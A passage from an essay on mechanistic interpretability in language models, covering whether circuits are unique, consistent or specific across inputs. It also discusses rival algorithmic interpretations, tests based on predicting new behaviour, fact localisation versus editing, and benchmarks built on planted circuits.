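The smallest subset that flipped an answer ranged from one neuron to eight. For the Lion King question, it was four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. So a group can be much larger than needed to flip the answer and still pass a comparison with random neurons.

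If disrupting either of two separate groups of components changes an answer, the answer may depend on both groups, as in the joint case with components A and B, so the groups need not be backups for each other.

The neurons in Yavuz's study mostly seem to contribute small amounts to a total. A formula that scaled and added their individual effects accounted for roughly 84–90% of the variation among subsets, depending on the model. Such small, additive contributions would also explain why disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers where the model's initial preference for the final answer was under 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. In the example with ten components, two sets of four can be disjoint. If six were needed, any two sets would share at least two components, although there would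 still be 210 smallest sufficient sets.

Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory, because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. He also searched only within 12 neurons per question, picked partly for their individual effects. Where he found no disjoint subsets, some may still exist among the neurons he left out. Whether a group looks unique depends on the model's initial margin as well as on the neurons, so the same group could look unique on one question and replaceable on another.

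### One task, many inputs

A circuit for a task is supposed to describe more than one prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether the same parts of a model matter from one example to the next (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others (specificity). They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, school science questions and the task with names.

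For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this list in at least half of the examples. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of a single example's list belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating another task's circuit. They did all this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons:

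| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A second way of estimating importance gave the same contrast. The circuits made of heads and layers are consistent but hardly specific, because circuits for different tasks share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Calling such a set "the addition circuit" would be misleading, because the other tasks use it too. Some parts were specific to addition, though. When Li and Subramani ablated only the parts that were in the addition circuit and not in the circuit it was compared with, accuracy fell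 by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The neurons are much more specific, but few of them recur. A researcher who reports a neuron circuit for addition mostly leaves out neurons that matter for one sum and not the next. The model may use different neurons for different numbers, in which case no single set is the circuit for addition. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might define a circuit as a fuzzy set that varies across inputs.

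The choice of method made a large difference. For heads and layers, two ways of estimating importance produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56. So two researchers using different methods on the same task may find less similar circuits than one researcher using a single method on two tasks. At least some of these differences reflect the methods and not the model, because both methods only approximate the effect of patching each part. Where they disagree about a part's effect, researchers can measure it by patching that part.

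### Spare parts and rival algorithms

Finding several sufficient circuits doesn't make the sufficiency of any one of them relative to the observer. Similarly, either of a patient's kidneys may be enough to keep her alive, whatever her doctors believe. A realist can stop claiming to have found *the* circuit and instead describe all the sufficient sets of components or, better, the contributions that make those sets sufficient.

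Rival algorithms are a bigger problem for her. The two kidneys are different organs, so we can add one to a list that already contains the other. But if one interpreter says a circuit sorts numbers and another says the same circuit counts them, we may not be able to accept both.

Whether the evidence can pick out one circuit depends on what the interpreters disagree about. They may disagree about the result of some intervention, as with the gates "not P" and "Q and not P", and then one of them is wrong and an experiment can show which. They may be describing the same calculation in different words. Or they may group the same activations into different variables, and each may correctly predict the results of interventions on her own variables. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two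 formulations seem to describe different underlying things but make identical predictions.

In the last case, each interpreter can truthfully say that the network implements her algorithm under a stated grouping. Neither can say that the network uses her algorithm *instead of* the other one, unless she has a reason to prefer her grouping. This supports the view that claims about algorithms are perspective-relative, but it does not make them observer-relative, since most groupings of a network's neurons fail the tests. Even in the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, only 4 of the 56 formulas they tried had a perfect assignment.

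Choosing the simplest explanation might rule out some rivals, but Méloux and colleagues doubt it would leave only one. They ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its competitor. They also mention the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each supports prediction and control. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to change the network's answers, but it leaves open whether two successful explanations actually conflict.

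### Comparing algorithms by the networks that run them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are the same interpretation of XOR, because any network that fits one fits the other once we swap the labels 0 and 1. Sorting and counting are different interpretations, because some networks do one but not the other.

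The standard works only at a fixed level of abstraction. If an interpretation has to specify every weight, only identical networks share it, whereas an interpretation that specifies only inputs and outputs is shared by all networks that give the same answers. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that allowing any translation between a network and an algorithm has much the same effect. An interpreter therefore has to decide how much detail matters before asking whether two interpretations are the same.

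The paper also describes a test that compares two networks without first interpreting either one. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, on the assumption that these variants still run the same algorithm. She then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If she repeats this *n* times, she makes 2*n* comparisons. The networks' score is

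congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *s* is the number of comparisons in which a network was at least as similar to its own variant. If it always is, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0, so the networks probably run different algorithms. If it is only half the time, *s* is *n* and the score is 1, and the test cannot tell the networks apart.

To test this on known algorithms, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two used counting. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks that ran the same program had high scores. Pairs that ran different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The activations therefore distinguished algorithms that give the same answers.

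They also compared language models on the task with names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and Pythia models another. The score averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

This is a good reply to the part of the problem that comes from counting one algorithm many times, but it leaves the rest. Suppose some networks implement only one of two algorithms, some implement only the other, and a third group fits both. The two algorithms are then not equivalent, yet a researcher studying a network in the third group still has two correct interpretations of it. The paper itself describes Méloux and colleagues' result as an overlap of this kind. The researcher also can't learn from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

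In practice, the supposedly fixed level of abstraction also depends on which alterations the researcher assumes will preserve the algorithm. For the language models, the researchers altered components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit for names. If GPT-2 has many circuits for that task, a component outside one of them may be inside another. Two researchers who began with different circuits could then alter different components and might disagree about whether two models run the same algorithm.

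## Whether predicting new behaviour separates real mechanisms from imposed ones

Two interpreters who have each found an algorithm that fits the same network can compare how well the algorithms predict the network's behaviour on inputs neither of them used. Geiger and colleagues propose a similar test. They accept a very flexible translation if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and they usually want to know how it will handle other cases.

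Suppose a child solves the puzzle about shapes and faces, and we think she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should solve the puzzle with shapes and arrows, because she only has to compare arrows in the step where she compared faces. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the first test did not measure the general ability, and that her internal state represented sameness only within some limited domain. The circuit *M*\*, which has no separate step for the second pair, gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

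Predicting new behaviour seems to be an objective test because an interpreter can't adjust her translation to fit answers she hasn't seen, and the weights alone determine those answers. The test also has some experimental support. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on untrained language models scored perfectly on familiar names but badly on new ones. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm will predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to states "native" to how the system works. This may be a reason to prefer linear maps.

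But the test can't define what it is for a network to use an algorithm. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers every possible input, so some contrived translation fits any input anyone could try, although nobody could construct that translation without first finding out how the network responds to those inputs. Prediction therefore helps expose translations that researchers fitted to a sample, but it doesn't show why a translation that fits every input would be wrong.

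An interpreter also has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. A network that compares faces correctly might fail with arrows because it can't recognise them, yet still use the algorithm for faces. The failure would limit the claim to faces without refuting it. Geiger and colleagues accept that tasks are often vague and that a good explanation depends on what its audience wants to know. An interpreter's interests can therefore determine which inputs she expects the algorithm to cover, but they don't determine whether the network uses it on those inputs.

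New inputs may not expose every false mechanism. The misleading variable for carrying in Llama-3.1-8B combined two directions in activation space. If the model has both directions for sums in general, patching the variable should also work on sums the search never used. The model's own mistakes provide a better test. If the model really uses the variable to carry, its answers should tend to be off by 10 when the variable has the wrong value.

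### Predicting which answers are right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict if a model's answer to a given question is right. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: the task with names, questions about prices, recall of facts, multiple-choice exam questions and instruction following.

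A price question might ask whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then answers yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues took algorithms like this from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find directions in activation space that carried the algorithms' inner variables.

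Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows in the simplest case:

1. Run the model on the new question, and record its answer and the activations that carry the variable.
2. Patch those activations into runs on *k* ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Calculate the proportion of patched runs that give the answer the model gave to the new question.

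If *y* is the model's answer to the new question and *y*ᵢ is its answer in the *i*th patched run, the score is

(1/*k*) × (number of runs in which *y*ᵢ = *y*)

A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer through the usual variable, so the answer is less likely to be right.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer, and with probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

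Knowing the mechanism was not always an advantage on ordinary inputs. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the task with names, compared with 0.935 for confidence. But on the price questions it scored 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

They then changed the inputs in ways that should not have affected the task but did lower the model's accuracy. The table gives results for four of the ten changes, using the best version of each method for which there were several:

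| Change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. This is good evidence that activity the model uses to reach an answer is a more reliable guide in new conditions than activity that only correlates with right answers.

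The work by Huang and colleagues is weaker evidence that prediction can separate real mechanisms from imposed ones, because they did not include a contrived translation for comparison. Counterfactual simulation also usually needs the model's answer before it can estimate whether that answer is right. Using the algorithm to predict the answer itself would be a more demanding test.

Directions that worked better in patching experiments were generally also better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. But some directions in early layers had strong effects when patched and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model probably easily computes the variables those directions represent, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two candidate locations do equally well under patching, researchers might prefer the one that predicts better.

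This is reasonable for someone who wants to detect errors, but it could lead her to reject a real part of the mechanism. Suppose the model always reads the price correctly and makes all its mistakes when it compares the price with the bounds. A direction that carries the price would be essential to producing the answer but useless for predicting whether the answer is right. To test whether the direction carries the price, she should try to predict how altering the direction changes the answer.

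### Finding a fact and changing it

A claim about where a network stores a fact seems to imply the prediction that someone who wants to change the fact should edit the network there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J completes correctly.

Hase and colleagues located each fact by the noise-and-restore method that Zhang and Nanda re-examined. Adding noise to "Space Needle", for example, lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the activations of some layers. The more of the lost probability this recovered, the more strongly the method associated those layers with the fact. Next, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

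The location of a fact barely predicted where editing would work. In the layer researchers usually edited, the correlation between the location results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success across facts and layers, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

On average, the edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there may have been little variation left to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and the location results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The location results added about 3 points even when the goal was to make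 the model give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matched the original experiment.

Hase and colleagues suggest that restoring activations shows where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit could therefore change the answer at a place that isn't the source of the fact, and they don't conclude that the locations found by restoring activations were wrong.

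*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a stronger reason to keep these questions separate. Earlier researchers had made a language model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a probe could use their activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads, it was much less effective, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

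Wang and Veitch then trained the best adjustment they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both sets worked about as well as an adjustment trained across every layer. When Wang and Veitch tried 24 heads individually, five of them each matched that result, though probes had not done well on any of the five.

Wang and Veitch conclude that successfully editing a behaviour at a location is little or no evidence that the location encodes it. Their experiment supports this for optimised edits, because training an edit can give a location a new influence on truthfulness even if it had little to do with truthfulness before. A flexible translation raises a similar problem when it does the algorithm's work itself. Patching in an activation from an ordinary run adds less new influence, so it remains better evidence of what the component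 normally does.

These results show that being able to change a behaviour at some place in the network doesn't mean the network normally produces it there. They also refute the advice to edit a fact wherever tracing locates it. But they don't refute a localisation claim that is only about what carries the fact in an ordinary run. That claim still needs evidence about ordinary runs, and tracing with noise may not be the best source of it.

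### Networks built around a program

Researchers could judge these methods more easily if they already knew the network's mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a readable program into transformer weights. The paper compares much interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

Compiled networks are unusually tidy, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to follow compiled programs. They matched each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer, then trained the network to satisfy three requirements:

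- It has to give the right answers.
- When researchers patch a part that matches a step, the network's answer has to change as the program's does.
- When they patch any other part, the answer has to stay the same.

An older training method omitted the third requirement. Networks trained that way could give correct answers and respond correctly to patches in the matched parts, but other parts also affected their output. When training included the third requirement, patching an unmatched part rarely had any effect. The weights were also distributed more like those of an ordinary trained network.

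Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. They measured how well each method ranked the planted connections above the others, not how often it found the exact circuit. ACDC did better than three of the other methods and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, a refined method that estimates effects from gradients. But the best method varied by network, and in one network ACDC did worse than three of the other methods.

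Exact recovery depends on the kind of network and on what counts as a match. Once Miller and colleagues used the appropriate ablation to define a compiled circuit, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a separate model to reconstruct programs from compiled weights. It reproduced the original exactly in just over 30% of cases, but over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Thurnherr and Riesen count all the equivalent programs as valid reconstructions, which is too generous if the aim is to find the algorithm the network uses. A program that multiplies by repeated addition is functionally equivalent to one that uses logarithms, even though their algorithms differ.

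Results are harder to judge in networks that nobody designed around a program. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no combination of search method and measure recovered the whole known circuit for the task with names. But that circuit is a human hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues found that intervening on GPT-2's first MLP layer almost always changed the answer, although Wang and colleagues had not studied that layer and the usual benchmark leaves it out of the circuit.

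*MIB* (2025), a benchmark with public leaderboards, compares methods for finding circuits in language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it, in which the organisers score circuits of several sizes by their faithfulness. This scoring does not rely on a circuit assumed to be correct, but two circuits with little in common can both score highly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) went back to planted circuits and added more networks, because its authors knew of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

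### Whether the planted circuit is the true one

A designer's intention does not make a planted circuit correct. A watchmaker may intend one gear to drive the minute hand but assemble the watch wrongly, so that another gear drives it instead. Gupta and colleagues effectively accept this, since they rejected the networks trained with the older method even though the intended circuits were the same.

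The evidence for the planted circuit comes from how the network responds to interventions, which again depends on the intervention chosen. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with patching, and the circuits also did well when the researchers replaced activations with averages. Zeroing them gave different results. In one network, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In another, zeroing the circuit's own parts never changed the output, but zeroing a part outside it sometimes did.

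Gupta and colleagues say their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Another explanation is possible because their training method allows a part outside the circuit to supply a steady signal, as Yavuz's neurons did on the questions about capitals, without failing the third requirement. The planted circuit would then leave out something the network needs.

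The same weights may also fit descriptions other than the designer's. Some would differ from hers only in wording, like the formulas for XOR that swap the meanings of 0 and 1. Others might differ more substantially, by dividing one of the planted steps into smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues matched steps to whole heads and MLP layers, or to entire layers in their network for the task with names, so their training did not determine how the network carries out each step internally.

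The designer has some evidence that an ordinary interpreter lacks. In a compiled network, the program explains why the weights have the values they do, and a different program would usually have produced different weights. A contrived translation fitted afterwards does not explain how the weights arose. This is a good reason to prefer the designer's account, but it is weaker for the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained, because the program determined which responses the training rewarded, and the training process found the weights.

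A researcher could find a planted circuit exactly and still make wrong predictions about what the network does with inputs from outside the task. Gupta and colleagues penalised the network if patching an unmatched part changed its answer, but only on inputs from the task. They point out that those parts need not stay constant on other inputs. Parts that had no effect on the answers in training might therefore affect them outside the task.
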